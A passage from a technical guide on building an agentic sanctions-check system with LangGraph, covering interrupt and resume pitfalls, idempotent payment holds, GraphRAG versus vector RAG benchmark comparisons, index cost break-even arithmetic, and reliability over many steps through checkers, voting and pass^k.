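1. The step places hold 1 on the account of Alder Parts GmbH and pauses.
2. A person refuses the hold. The step restarts from its first line and places hold 2.
3. This time `interrupt` returns the refusal. The variable `hold` now refers to hold 2, so the program lifts hold 2.

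Hold 1 is still in place, even though the person refused it and the state contains the refusal. The supplier goes unpaid until somebody finds Hold 1 in the payment system.

One team describes this behaviour in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*. The team's code had to run once per interrupt, so it considered splitting its steps in two, which it called "ceremony forced by the runtime". It also found an internal flag that shows whether a step is resuming, but the flag changes on ordinary retries too, so it can't reliably show that a person has answered.

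The split is worth the extra code for a payment hold:

```python
def ask_person(state):
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Place this hold?",
                        "account": state["account"],
                        "sources": state["sources"]})
    return {"approved": answer is True}

def place_hold(state):
    if not state["approved"] or not still_controlled(state):
        return {"hold": None}
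    hold = payments.place_hold(state["account"], key=state["hold_key"])
    return {"hold": hold}
```

Resuming now repeats only `ask_person`, which takes no action of its own. `still_controlled` repeats the sanctions and ownership lookups, because Cedar may have sold its stake while the request was waiting. The code compares the answer with `True` because Python treats the text "no" as true in a plain `if` test, so a form that returned text could turn a refusal into a hold. Since version 1.2.12, a developer can also specify the type of answer LangGraph should accept.

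Moving the action after the pause doesn't prevent every repeat. The process might crash after the payment service has placed the hold but before LangGraph has saved the result, and `place_hold` would then run again on recovery. *Durable Execution*, a post by the vendor Diagrid, describes the same problem with card charges and emails. Saved progress only prevents steps recorded as complete from running again, so an outside system needs its own protection against duplicates.

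The idempotency key, `hold_key`, provides that protection. The payment service stores the key with the first request and returns the existing hold if the same key arrives again. An earlier step has to create the key and save it in the state, because a random key created inside `place_hold` would be different on each attempt. The account number alone would be a poor key, because if somebody lifted the hold and the firm needed a new one a month later, the service could treat the new request as a repeat.

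Some payment services don't support such keys. With those services, the step can check for an existing hold before placing one, but two runs could still place duplicate holds if both check before either acts.

A firm that needs an immediate hold can put the call to the payment service in a `task`, a unit of work inside a step. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, LangGraph saves a completed task's result and reuses it when the step restarts. The program would then retrieve hold 1 and lift it after a refusal. The task still needs an idempotency key, because the program can crash before LangGraph saves the result.

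The same key is useful when a developer reruns an old investigation to find a fault. LangGraph can restart a run from any checkpoint, but it then repeats every later step, including requests to outside services. A rerun may also take a different course because the model can reply differently. Connecting reruns to a test copy of the payment system is safest.

### Interrupts that go astray

When a step calls `interrupt` to ask a person a question, LangGraph pauses the step by raising a special exception, a mechanism Python normally uses for errors. If the call sits inside code that catches all exceptions, that code catches the pause too. The person never receives the question, and the run continues with the error-handling code. Error-handling code around an interrupt should therefore catch only the specific errors it is meant to handle.

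When one step has several interrupts, an answer can also go to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by order. Suppose a step pauses for a person to identify the supplier on each of two invoices marked "Alder Parts". The person assigns the first invoice to the GmbH, and the step pauses again at the second. Meanwhile, a colleague enters the missing account on the first invoice. When the person assigns the second invoice to Alder Parts Ltd, the step restarts and skips the first question because it no longer needs an answer. The question about the second invoice now comes first, so it gets the first answer, "GmbH", and the system could place a hold on the wrong company.

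Asking only one question per step avoids the problem. LangChain's ready-made approval component can also pause separately for each tool call and use an ID to match each answer to its call. This option has been available since version 1.4.6 of the LangChain library, but it is not yet the default.

### Changing the program during a pause

If the program changes while a run waits a week for approval, LangGraph resumes the run from its saved state using the new code, which is safe for only some changes.

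| Change | Effect on a paused run |
|---|---|
| Add a step or change a transition | The run can resume |
| Rename or remove the step that runs next | The run fails |
| Add a field | The run can resume |
| Rename a field | The run loses the field's saved value |
| Change a field's type | The run may fail or misread old data |

Renaming `relations` to `ownership` is more dangerous than a change that makes the run fail, because it is harder to notice. The saved ownership chain disappears, and the next control check finds nothing.

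A rule change can make a paused run inconsistent even if every field stays the same. If the firm lowers its threshold for control from 50% to 25% during the pause, the run will have selected suppliers under the old rule but will do the final check under the new one. The developer can save the rules' version number in the state and send runs with an old number back to the control check.

Since version 1.2, an operator can also ask running programs to stop after the current round and save a checkpoint, which makes upgrades more orderly. Any step in progress finishes first, including its retries.

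Going back to an older version can be harder than upgrading. Deep Agents 0.6.0 changed the format of its saved histories, and earlier versions can't read the new format. Upgrading also carries some risk, and LangChain once withdrew a LangGraph release over an "unintended merging strategy regression". A team should pin the exact version it uses and test resuming a paused run before switching to another.

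### Choosing the next step

A conditional transition can follow a rule in code or a reply from the model. Code is better when the rule is easy to write and a wrong transition would have serious consequences. After the control check, for instance, the program should continue to contracts and invoices if `controlled` contains a supplier, and otherwise go to the answer. A model could make the same choice, but it might make a mistake and would add no new information.

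A model is more useful than a fixed rule when the next step depends on what a document means. If an annual report shows that a trust holds a company's shares, the next place to look could be a trust deed, a court filing or another register. A developer can't list all such cases in advance. A fixed rule that looks for shareholders would find none and might treat the company as the end of the chain.

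A graph can also use both the model and code to choose the next step. The model picks one label from a short list, and code connects each label to a step. Capozzi and Helbing's sorting stage works much this way. If the model returns a label that isn't on the list, the program should stop or ask a person, because a default route to the answer step would hide the failure.

Fixed transitions also limit the damage from a bad choice. If the only way to reach `place_hold` is through `ask_person`, the model can't skip the question, whatever it replies. This protection disappears if the developer also gives the model the payment function as a tool.

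A leftover transition can also defeat the approval step. In LangGraph, a step can return a `Command` that updates the state and names the next step, but any fixed transition from that step still runs too. For example, a developer might connect `ask_person` to `place_hold` with a fixed transition, later add a `Command` that sends refusals to the answer step, and forget to delete the old transition. After a refusal, both steps would run. The check inside `place_hold` would still prevent the hold, so it is worth checking for approval there even if the route seems to guarantee it.

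LangChain 1.5 added a beta component that blocks tool calls a model classifies as risky. It may catch cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but its classifications are probabilistic, so a requirement that every hold has an approval should stay in code.

### Other frameworks

Temporal, a general system for long-running programs, can run LangGraph programs and take over saving their progress. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a program with interrupts then needs only LangGraph's in-memory checkpointer. Temporal also retries much more than LangGraph after failures. Its *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* gives a default of unlimited retries, with a first delay of one second that doubles up to 100 seconds. This helps when a company register is down for an hour, but it could create many duplicates of a hold that has no idempotency key.

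Workflows, a framework from the company LlamaIndex, lets developers set a retry policy for each step. When the retries run out, the whole workflow fails unless the developer has declared an error handler, as LlamaIndex's *Retry steps* explains. For a sanctions check, failing visibly is a better default than answering from partial evidence.

Eino, a framework from the open-source group CloudWeGo, has the same restart problem as LangGraph and a second one. CloudWeGo's *Interrupt & CheckPoint Manual* describes a form of interrupt after which the step reruns with an empty input instead of the original. A hold step would have to save the account number in the state before pausing, or it would resume without it.

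A team can also combine frameworks. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) built the research assistant described in *The Denario project* with both LangGraph and AG2, a framework organised around conversations between agents. They wrote some modules, including the one that generates research ideas, in both frameworks. The main reason to add Temporal to the buyer's system would be that the buyer already runs it and has staff who know how to recover failed runs. Otherwise, LangGraph with a database checkpointer covers the same needs with fewer parts.

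None of these frameworks checks whether the content of the state is true. If the model misreads Cedar's stake in Birch as 6%, the number still has the right type, so no step fails and no retry starts. The control check correctly calculates that 6% is below the threshold, and the run ends normally with an empty list of controlled suppliers. If the process crashes partway, LangGraph restores the wrong figure. Only comparing the stake with its source sentence could reveal the error, and the developer has to add that step.

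## Comparing the system with simpler designs

A graph and an agent are separate additions to vector RAG, and either can raise costs without improving the answers. A test of the finished system against plain vector RAG can't show which of the two helped. To find out, a developer needs four systems that use the same documents, model and questions:

| | One retrieval | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search | A | B |
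| Graph search | C | D |

Suppose vector search scores A without an agent and B with one, and graph search scores C without an agent and D with one. The graph then adds C − A without an agent and D − B with one. The agent adds B − A to vector search and D − C to graph search. Many published comparisons leave out at least one of these four systems, or change something besides the graph and the agent.

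### Broad questions about a whole collection

Edge and colleagues tested Microsoft GraphRAG on broad questions, such as how podcast guests view the effect of privacy laws on technology. For each of two collections, podcast transcripts and news articles, a model generated five kinds of user, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, for a total of 125 questions. Such questions have no single right answer, so a model compared answers from two systems at a time and picked the better one on each of several criteria.

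The systems that drew on the whole collection beat vector RAG on comprehensiveness (how fully an answer covers the question) in 72% to 83% of comparisons for the podcasts and 72% to 80% for the news. Vector RAG gave the more direct answers in every comparison.

One of the systems that beat vector RAG had no graph and ran the global-search procedure on the original text instead of on community summaries. It is a more informative baseline than vector RAG because it separates the effect of the graph from the effect of reading everything. The judging model rated answers from community summaries slightly better than answers from the original text. At the best-performing summary levels, their win rates for comprehensiveness were 57% on the podcasts and 64% on the news.

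Edge and colleagues also counted the separate factual claims in each answer, which measures how much an answer contains but not whether it is true. For the news articles, answers contained on average 34.2 claims with the top-level community summaries, 32.9 with the original text and 25.2 with vector RAG. Both differences from vector RAG were statistically significant, but the difference between the summaries and the original text was not. Most of the gain in coverage therefore seems to come from reading the whole collection, and the graph mainly reduced the number of tokens needed to do so. For the podcasts, the model had to read 26,657 tokens of top-level summaries per question, compared with 1,014,611 tokens of original text. The most detailed summaries still required 746,100 tokens.

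### Bias when a model picks the better answer

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a model compare the two sets of answers. Since both runs used the same method, each set should have won about half the time. But GPT-4o-mini chose one set over the other by 90% to 10%, and four other models made the same mistake. The winning answers were longer and always came first in the prompt.

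Length had a large effect even after the researchers corrected for order. For answers of about 200 tokens, win rates could differ by more than 50 percentage points when one answer was 25 tokens longer than the other. Chance also affected the results, even with both order and length corrected. In five repeats of one comparison between vector RAG and a graph method, each method won twice and they tied once.

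Zeng and colleagues score each pair of answers in both orders, have the model rewrite the shorter answer to match the longer one's length, and repeat the comparison 25 times. Under this procedure, LightRAG won 39% of its comparisons with vector RAG on a collection of farming textbooks, compared with the 66.7% its developers had reported. Some of the drop is due to other changes, because Zeng and colleagues also allowed ties and wrote new questions. Microsoft GraphRAG still ranked above vector RAG, though by less than earlier papers suggested. The length correction is imperfect, since lengthening a good short answer may make it worse.

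The questions used to compare systems can also be poor. For a Harry Potter novel, the usual method generated a question about how to predict box-office success, which no retrieval system could answer from the book. Forty readers rated questions generated this way 2.92 out of 5 for whether they could be answered from the text, compared with 4.40 for questions written from specific entities and passages.

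These findings make the win rates in the Microsoft GraphRAG paper less convincing, but they don't overturn its main result. Edge and colleagues repeated each comparison five times, which reduces the effect of chance. They also counted the claims in each answer, and the order of two answers can't affect that count. Length can, because a longer answer has room for more claims. The judging model produced a clear winner on comprehensiveness in only a third of the comparisons, and its choice matched the claim counts in 78% of those.

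The buyer's firm can avoid most of this problem because the right answer to its question is a list of suppliers and contracts. A program can compare the registration and contract numbers in an answer with a list that a person has checked.

### Questions with known answers

The benchmark by Xiang and colleagues separates questions about simple facts from questions that require connecting several facts. It uses a collection of old novels and a collection of medical guidelines, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The vector baseline includes reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages by relevance before the best ones go into the prompt. The scores combine similarity to the reference answer with factual agreement, so they aren't percentages of correct answers.

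| Method | Novels: facts | Novels: complex reasoning | Medical: facts | Medical: complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG with reranking | 60.92 | 42.93 | 64.73 | 58.64 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.29 | 50.93 | 38.63 | 47.04 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.14 | 53.38 | 66.28 | 61.98 |

On the novels, Microsoft GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 both did better than vector RAG at complex reasoning, but neither did better on factual questions. On the medical guidelines, Microsoft GraphRAG did worse than vector RAG on both kinds of question, largely because of its retrieval. For medical facts, it retrieved 38% of the needed evidence, against 88% for vector RAG, and its retrieved text scored 5.67 out of 100 for relevance to the question. HippoRAG 2, which returns original passages, beat vector RAG on both kinds of medical question, but by no more than 3.3 points. "GraphRAG" is therefore too broad a category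 for a buying decision, because two graph methods can differ more from each other than either does from vector RAG.

The paper's figures for prompt length are less reliable, because its table and text differ. For Microsoft GraphRAG's global search on the novels, the table gives an average of about 331,000 tokens, while the text gives a maximum of about 40,000. The table's figure for local search, Microsoft's version of neighbourhood search, is 38,707 tokens, so the text may report that figure by mistake. The table and text also disagree on LightRAG, by a factor of ten. They agree on about 1,000 tokens for HippoRAG 2, only slightly more than the 879 for vector RAG.

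*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) kept the chunk size, embedding model and answering model the same across methods. With Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model, vector RAG did best on single-fact questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, scoring 64.8 to HippoRAG 2's 61.0. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, HippoRAG 2 scored 63.0 and vector RAG 60.0. These gaps are much smaller than those in some comparisons of agents.

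A second set of multi-hop questions, built from news articles, includes questions about the timing of events and questions that the documents can't answer. The correct response to an unanswerable question is to say that the information is insufficient. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Method | All questions | Timing of events | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 67.0 | 30.7 | 96.0 |
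| HippoRAG 2 | 70.3 | 49.9 | 85.7 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 69.0 | 50.6 | 80.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, community summaries | 64.4 | 53.3 | 19.3 |

The last column is very important for a sanctions check, because the firm's documents may not name a supplier's owner. When the model used a search of community summaries, it still answered about four out of five unanswerable questions. Vector RAG was the safest method on these questions but the worst on timing, and an overall average doesn't show either result.

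Han and colleagues also tested a graph version that gave the model only the extracted relations, without the source text. It scored 41.2% overall on the news questions. The graph built from HotpotQA's texts contained only about 66% of the entities needed as answers, so many questions could not be answered from the graph alone, however good the retrieval. These results support keeping the source passages alongside the graph.

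Reranking and repeated retrieval generally improved both vector RAG and the graph methods. With these additions, the graph methods usually still beat vector RAG on the multi-hop news questions. Local search with repeated retrieval was the exception, doing notably badly on unanswerable questions.

### Whether an agent can replace the graph

An agent can also follow the ownership chain from Alder Parts GmbH to Cedar Group without a graph, by running repeated text searches. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (April 2026) introduces a benchmark, RAGSearch, to test whether such searches make the graph unnecessary.

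The benchmark covers all four kinds of system, on three sets of simple questions and three sets of multi-hop questions. Two of its agents, Search-o1 and GraphSearch, follow instructions without further training. Search-o1 decides when to search as it reasons, and GraphSearch splits the question and checks the evidence. Two other agents were trained by reinforcement learning, one for vector search and one for graphs. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for the three multi-hop sets. They compare vector search with the best of five graph methods on each set.

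| System | Vector search | Best graph method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Trained agents | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

The paper reports that agents which need no training narrow the gap between graph and vector search from 27.23 to 26.59 points. The second figure is the mean of about 21.6 points under Search-o1 and 31.6 under GraphSearch. Search-o1 narrowed the gap by lowering the graph's score, while the average for vector search hardly moved. GraphSearch widened the gap because it improved the graph's score more than that of vector search. These results therefore give little support to the idea that an agent makes up for a missing graph. On the simple questions, the average gap was between 0.5 and 5.1 points, depending on the agent.

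The comparisons behind the large multi-hop gaps have a serious flaw. The vector systems searched all of Wikipedia as of 2018, while the graph systems searched collections built from the background passages supplied with the test questions. Finding the right passage is much easier in a small, relevant collection, so the comparisons mix the effect of the graph with the effect of the collection. It is hard to tell how much this matters. In one check on HotpotQA with Search-o1, vector search and HippoRAG 2 found nearly the same share of the needed documents (79.4% and 80.3%), yet their answer scores differed by almost nine points. A fair test would give both systems the same documents. Han and colleagues did this and found HippoRAG 2 only about three points ahead on HotpotQA.

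The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. A long answer has more chances to contain the right name, while the F1 score penalises words that aren't in the reference answer. Under F1, the graph's advantage on HotpotQA with one retrieval was 13.6 points instead of 27.7, and with Search-o1 it was 2.5 instead of 9.0. On MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop set, Search-o1's gap was almost the same under both measures, at nearly 20 points. F1 is of little use for judging GraphSearch, whose long answers scored below 15 on every set tested.

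All the answering models in RAGSearch came from the Qwen2.5 family, and most were small. Across four of the question sets, the graph's average advantage for the trained agents fell from 14.7 to 9.8 points as the model grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. For Search-o1, the average advantage fell only from 7.8 to 7.2 points as the model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and on MuSiQue it rose from 19.8 to 23.4. The graph may help larger models less on average, but these results don't show that it stops helping on hard multi-hop questions.

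### A comparison on medical records

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compares nine designs on a biomedical database with about 129,000 entities, such as genes and diseases, and 8.1 million relations. Each entity has a text description. People wrote the questions, which often ask for entities that meet several conditions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered them. The table shows how often the first entity in the answer was right, and the average share of all the right entities that appeared among the first 20.

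| Design | First entity right | Right entities found |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, one retrieval | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Descriptions with direct relations added as text, one retrieval | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Descriptions and graph search, one retrieval | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Agent that searches descriptions | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| Agent that searches descriptions and the graph | 60.6% | 71.3% |

The simplest use of the relations gave the best result in the first column. The researchers listed each entity's direct relations at the end of its description before indexing, then used ordinary vector RAG. This did better than searching the graph. The agent that searched only descriptions came within a point of this method and found more of the right entities overall.

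Giving that agent a graph tool lowered its first-entity score by 8.3 points, whereas adding graph search to the one-retrieval system raised that system's score by 2.8. The agent also used about 466,000 tokens per question with the graph tool, against 237,000 without it. Many of these tokens were repeated, because every new call included the whole history. After Chen and colleagues removed duplicates and wrote relations more compactly, the agent with both tools used 272,000 tokens per question. Its first-entity score rose to 64.2%, and it found 80.4% of the right entities, more than any other design. The share of right entities found matters more than the first-entity score to a buyer who needs every controlled supplier.

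The test was small. Its scores match fractions of 109 questions, so each question is worth about 0.9 points, and the 2.8-point gain from graph search amounts to three questions. The test covered only one database and one model. The graph tool collected nearby relations for the model to read rather than running a query with conditions on dates and shares.

The model can also leave retrieved evidence out of its answer. In one configuration of graph search, the retrieved material contained 83.5% of the right entities, but the model included only 47.9% in its answer. The ones it missed appeared on average 37% of the way through the material, compared with 11% for the ones it included. In another test, batched searches raised the agent's coverage to 94.4%, while its first-entity score fell to 54.1%. More retrieval can make answers worse. If the buyer's system finds 40 controlled suppliers, code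 should copy the list from the query result into the answer.

### An agent without a graph

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline, neither of which used a graph. The pipeline checked whether a question needed a search, rewrote the question, searched and reranked the results. The agent had only a search tool, which it could use any number of times.

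The agent was better than the pipeline at rewriting questions, and its searches averaged 55.6 for the quality of the ranked results, compared with 52.8. But it was worse at sorting out poor results. The pipeline with its reranker averaged 49.5 on two question sets, while the agent scored 43.9, below plain vector RAG at 45.5. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, an average of 53% of the documents were the same as before.

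Neither the agent nor the pipeline was consistently better at deciding when to search. On finance and grammar questions, the agent was slightly more accurate. When verifying factual claims, the agent searched for only 49.3% of those that needed it, compared with 84.4% for the pipeline. The paper attributes this low recall to needless searches, but those would lower precision instead. An agent's tendency to skip necessary searches is another reason to keep the sanctions check as a fixed step.

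On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. The questions weren't chosen to require several hops, so the test shows little about how useful an agent is for tracing ownership chains. It does show that adding a reranker can improve a system more than letting it search again. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend adding a reranking step to agents.

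### Choosing the simplest adequate design

These comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier to write the answers, so the exact gaps are a poor guide to a system built on a 2026 model. The firm needs to test the designs on its own documents. In the following order, it tests the cheapest designs first and stops at the first one that is good enough.

1. **Write the test questions and the required standard.** The questions should include ownership chains of different lengths, invoices that say only "Alder Parts", suppliers with no sanctioned owner and suppliers with no owner on file. Count missed suppliers separately from wrongly accused ones, because the two mistakes have different costs.
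2. **Try a fixed database query.** This is enough if the ownership relations, sanctions and renewal dates are already in tables.
3. **Try vector RAG with reranking.** This is the baseline if the facts are in text. If the ownership documents fit into one prompt, test that too, since it removes retrieval errors. The missed entities in Chen and colleagues' test are a reason to check whether the model overlooks material far into the prompt.
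4. **Add direct relations to each company's text.** Birch Holding's entry would then record both that Cedar Group owns 60% of it and that it owns Alder Parts GmbH. A search that finds this one entry has the whole chain. Longer chains would need more entries.
5. **Test a graph and an agent separately.** Build systems B and C from the table at the start of this section before building D. If vector search with an agent fixes the remaining errors, the firm may not need to maintain a graph.
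6. **Combine them only if D is clearly better than both B and C.** Otherwise keep the cheaper of the two.

Every system in the test should use the same documents and model, with a similar token limit. The vector system should have a reranker if the graph system has one. The questions on which two systems disagree are also worth reading. If the graph system fixes six errors and introduces four on a 100-question test, the net gain is two points, but the new errors may be worse than the ones it fixed.

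A firm can also send different questions to different systems. Han and colleagues found that results improved when they chose between vector RAG and GraphRAG by type of question, and also when they combined the evidence from both. The buyer's firm could use a fixed rule to send ownership questions to a database and questions about contract wording to vector search.

### When an index pays for itself

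An index costs money once, apart from updates, while the cost of answering recurs with every question. Suppose the index costs I and saves s on each question. It has paid for itself after N questions, where

N = I / s

The savings from an index can cover its cost when the alternative is to read the whole collection for each question. For the podcast transcripts, top-level summaries save 987,954 input tokens per question. RAGSearch reports that a Microsoft GraphRAG index costs $13.19 per million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini. If that model costs $0.15 per million input tokens, each question saves about $0.148, and the savings cover the cost of the index after about 89 questions. The most detailed summaries save only 268,511 tokens per question, so they take about 330 questions. These estimates are rough because they ignore output tokens and take the indexing cost from a different collection.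 They would not change if indexing and answering prices rose or fell by the same percentage.

Compared with vector RAG, a graph usually saves nothing per question, so it has to pay for itself through better answers. Let g be the increase in the share of correct answers, V the average cost of a wrong answer, and e the extra cost of each question. Then

N = I / (g · V − e)

If g · V is no larger than e, the index never pays for itself.

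Suppose the buyer's firm has 20 million tokens of documents. RAGSearch reports an indexing price of $2.85 per million tokens for HippoRAG 2, so the index costs $57. Suppose also that checking merged companies and missing owners takes $5,000 of staff time, that finding and correcting a wrong answer costs $50, and that e is close to zero. All of these amounts except the indexing price are invented.

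| Gain in correct answers | Cost of a wrong answer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | $50 | About 3,370 |
| 10 points | $50 | About 1,010 |
| 3 points | $5,000 | About 34 |

The gains of 3 and 10 points are close to HippoRAG 2's advantage over vector RAG on multi-hop news questions and on complex questions about novels. The model's charge for building the index hardly affects the result, because checking the graph costs far more. At 20 questions a month, the first case takes 14 years to break even. The third takes less than two months, but only if the graph reduces the expensive errors. A graph that connects more owners but also leads to made-up answers when the documents have none could raise the average score and still cost the firm money.

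Upkeep can also change the result. In the first case, 20 questions a month bring a benefit of $30, so the graph never pays for itself if checking new documents costs more than $30 a month.

An agent has no upfront indexing cost to recover, so its extra accuracy only has to justify the extra cost of each question. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the graph tool in the first version of Chen and colleagues' agent added about $0.69 per question. If a wrong answer costs $50, the tool would have to raise the share of correct answers by about 1.4 percentage points to cover that expense. In their test, it lowered the first-entity score instead.

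## Measuring reliability over many steps

An agent can need 20 or more steps to trace a supplier's owners, check its contracts and match its invoices, and a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. Average accuracy on short questions is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole run succeeds. It also doesn't show whether the agent will give the same answer if asked again.

### How errors compound

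Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

p^n

If p is 0.95, a chain of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

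H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate (s) of 50%, the number of steps an agent can complete (H) is about 14 if each step is 95% accurate, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it allows runs about ten times as long.

The formula can underestimate reliability, because some mistakes do no harm and later steps sometimes correct others. It overestimates reliability if one mistake makes the next more likely.

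### Adding a checker

Suppose a second model call checks each result, catches a share d of the errors and allows one retry. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if the first attempt is wrong, the checker notices and the retry is right:

p + (1 − p) · d · p

The table shows the effect on a 20-step chain in which each attempt is right 95% of the time.

| Checker | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
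|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 96.4% | 48% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but also rejects 10% of correct results | 98.3% | 71% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but half of the retries after an error fail | 97.0% | 54% |

The formula assumes that the checker raises no false alarms and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. If the checker also rejects a share f of correct results, some retries replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the success rate per step becomes

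p + p · (1 − p) · (d − f)

A checker that rejects right and wrong results equally often therefore adds cost and no accuracy.

Errors that the worker and the checker share are harder to detect. Suppose the graph has merged the two suppliers called "Alder Parts", and the model assigns an invoice to the GmbH. A checker that reads the same merged entity will find nothing wrong, and a retry would probably give the same answer.

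A developer can easily overestimate d by testing the checker on planted errors. Suppose it catches 80% of those, but half of the worker's real errors come from material that also misleads the checker. If it misses all of these, d is 40%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 53% of the time instead of 79%. Mistakes from real runs give a better estimate of d. The checker also needs separate evidence, such as the registration number in the supplier account, and code can make that comparison without a model.

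### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant over a long task. The prompt included a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. Nearly all the tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

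To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones and varied the share that were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start because the prompt was longer. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its prompt contains its own earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

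Reasoning largely removed the problem. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns from the prompt helped, while telling the model to check its own answers helped only partly. Reasoning also let models do more work in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

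Adding numbers is much simpler than tracing owners, but the researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests. This is a reason to keep old attempts out of later prompts. A LangGraph program can do this by giving each call only the fields it needs, though that doesn't protect against an error in one of those fields.

### Voting on very small steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that handles long tasks by making each model call as small as possible. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The 20-disk version it solved takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed with more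 than five or six disks.

Each model call in MAKER makes one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more often wrong.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

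1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

In the 20-step chain with 95% accuracy per step, a lead of two votes would raise the success rate from 36% to about 95% and need about 2.2 votes per step on average. A lead of three would raise it to 99.7% and need about 3.3. MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning that made roughly one error per thousand short replies.

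The calculation assumes that votes fail independently. In a trial with 10,000 steps, no step failed in both of two runs. At that error rate, the trial rules out a large overlap between the runs' errors, but it could easily have missed a few unusually hard steps in a million. The full run contained such steps, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers counted long and badly formatted replies as votes, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those replies made such shared errors less common.

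Voting lowers accuracy when the model is wrong more often than right. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%.

Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly, but they used it on answers that each combined many additions. Meyerson and colleagues show that as each vote covers more steps, fewer replies get every step right, and the computation needed to reach a reliable majority grows exponentially.

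Open retrieval tasks lack most of the conditions that made MAKER work. The researchers supplied the strategy, each position had one right move, the prompt contained everything needed to find it, and the program could compare votes by exact match. When an agent looks for the company behind a trust, several searches may be reasonable, and nobody knows in advance how many it will take. If the register extract that names the owner is missing from the collection, every vote may be for the same wrong answer, that the trust is independent.

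The buyer's system can still use voting for small questions with one short answer, such as what percentage a source sentence gives for Cedar's stake in Birch. Voting would not help decide whether the graph contains the right companies.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Pass^k is the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. Pass@k is useful for writing code, where tests can pick out the version that works, but a buyer has no such test for choosing between conflicting answers.

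Two systems with an average success rate of 75% can have very different values of pass^8:

- If a system always succeeds on 75 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 25, its pass^8 is 75%.
- If a system has a 75% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.75^8, or about 10%.

The failures of the former are easier to manage, because the firm can find the 25 difficult tasks and give them to a person.

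*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts. In its test, a model plays a customer who wants to change an order or a flight, and a program then checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so many of the failures must have fallen on the same tasks. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

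To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and averages this fraction over the tasks:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing 0.8 instead gives 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate requires at least k runs of each task, so five runs aren't enough to estimate pass^8.

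### Whether newer models are more reliable

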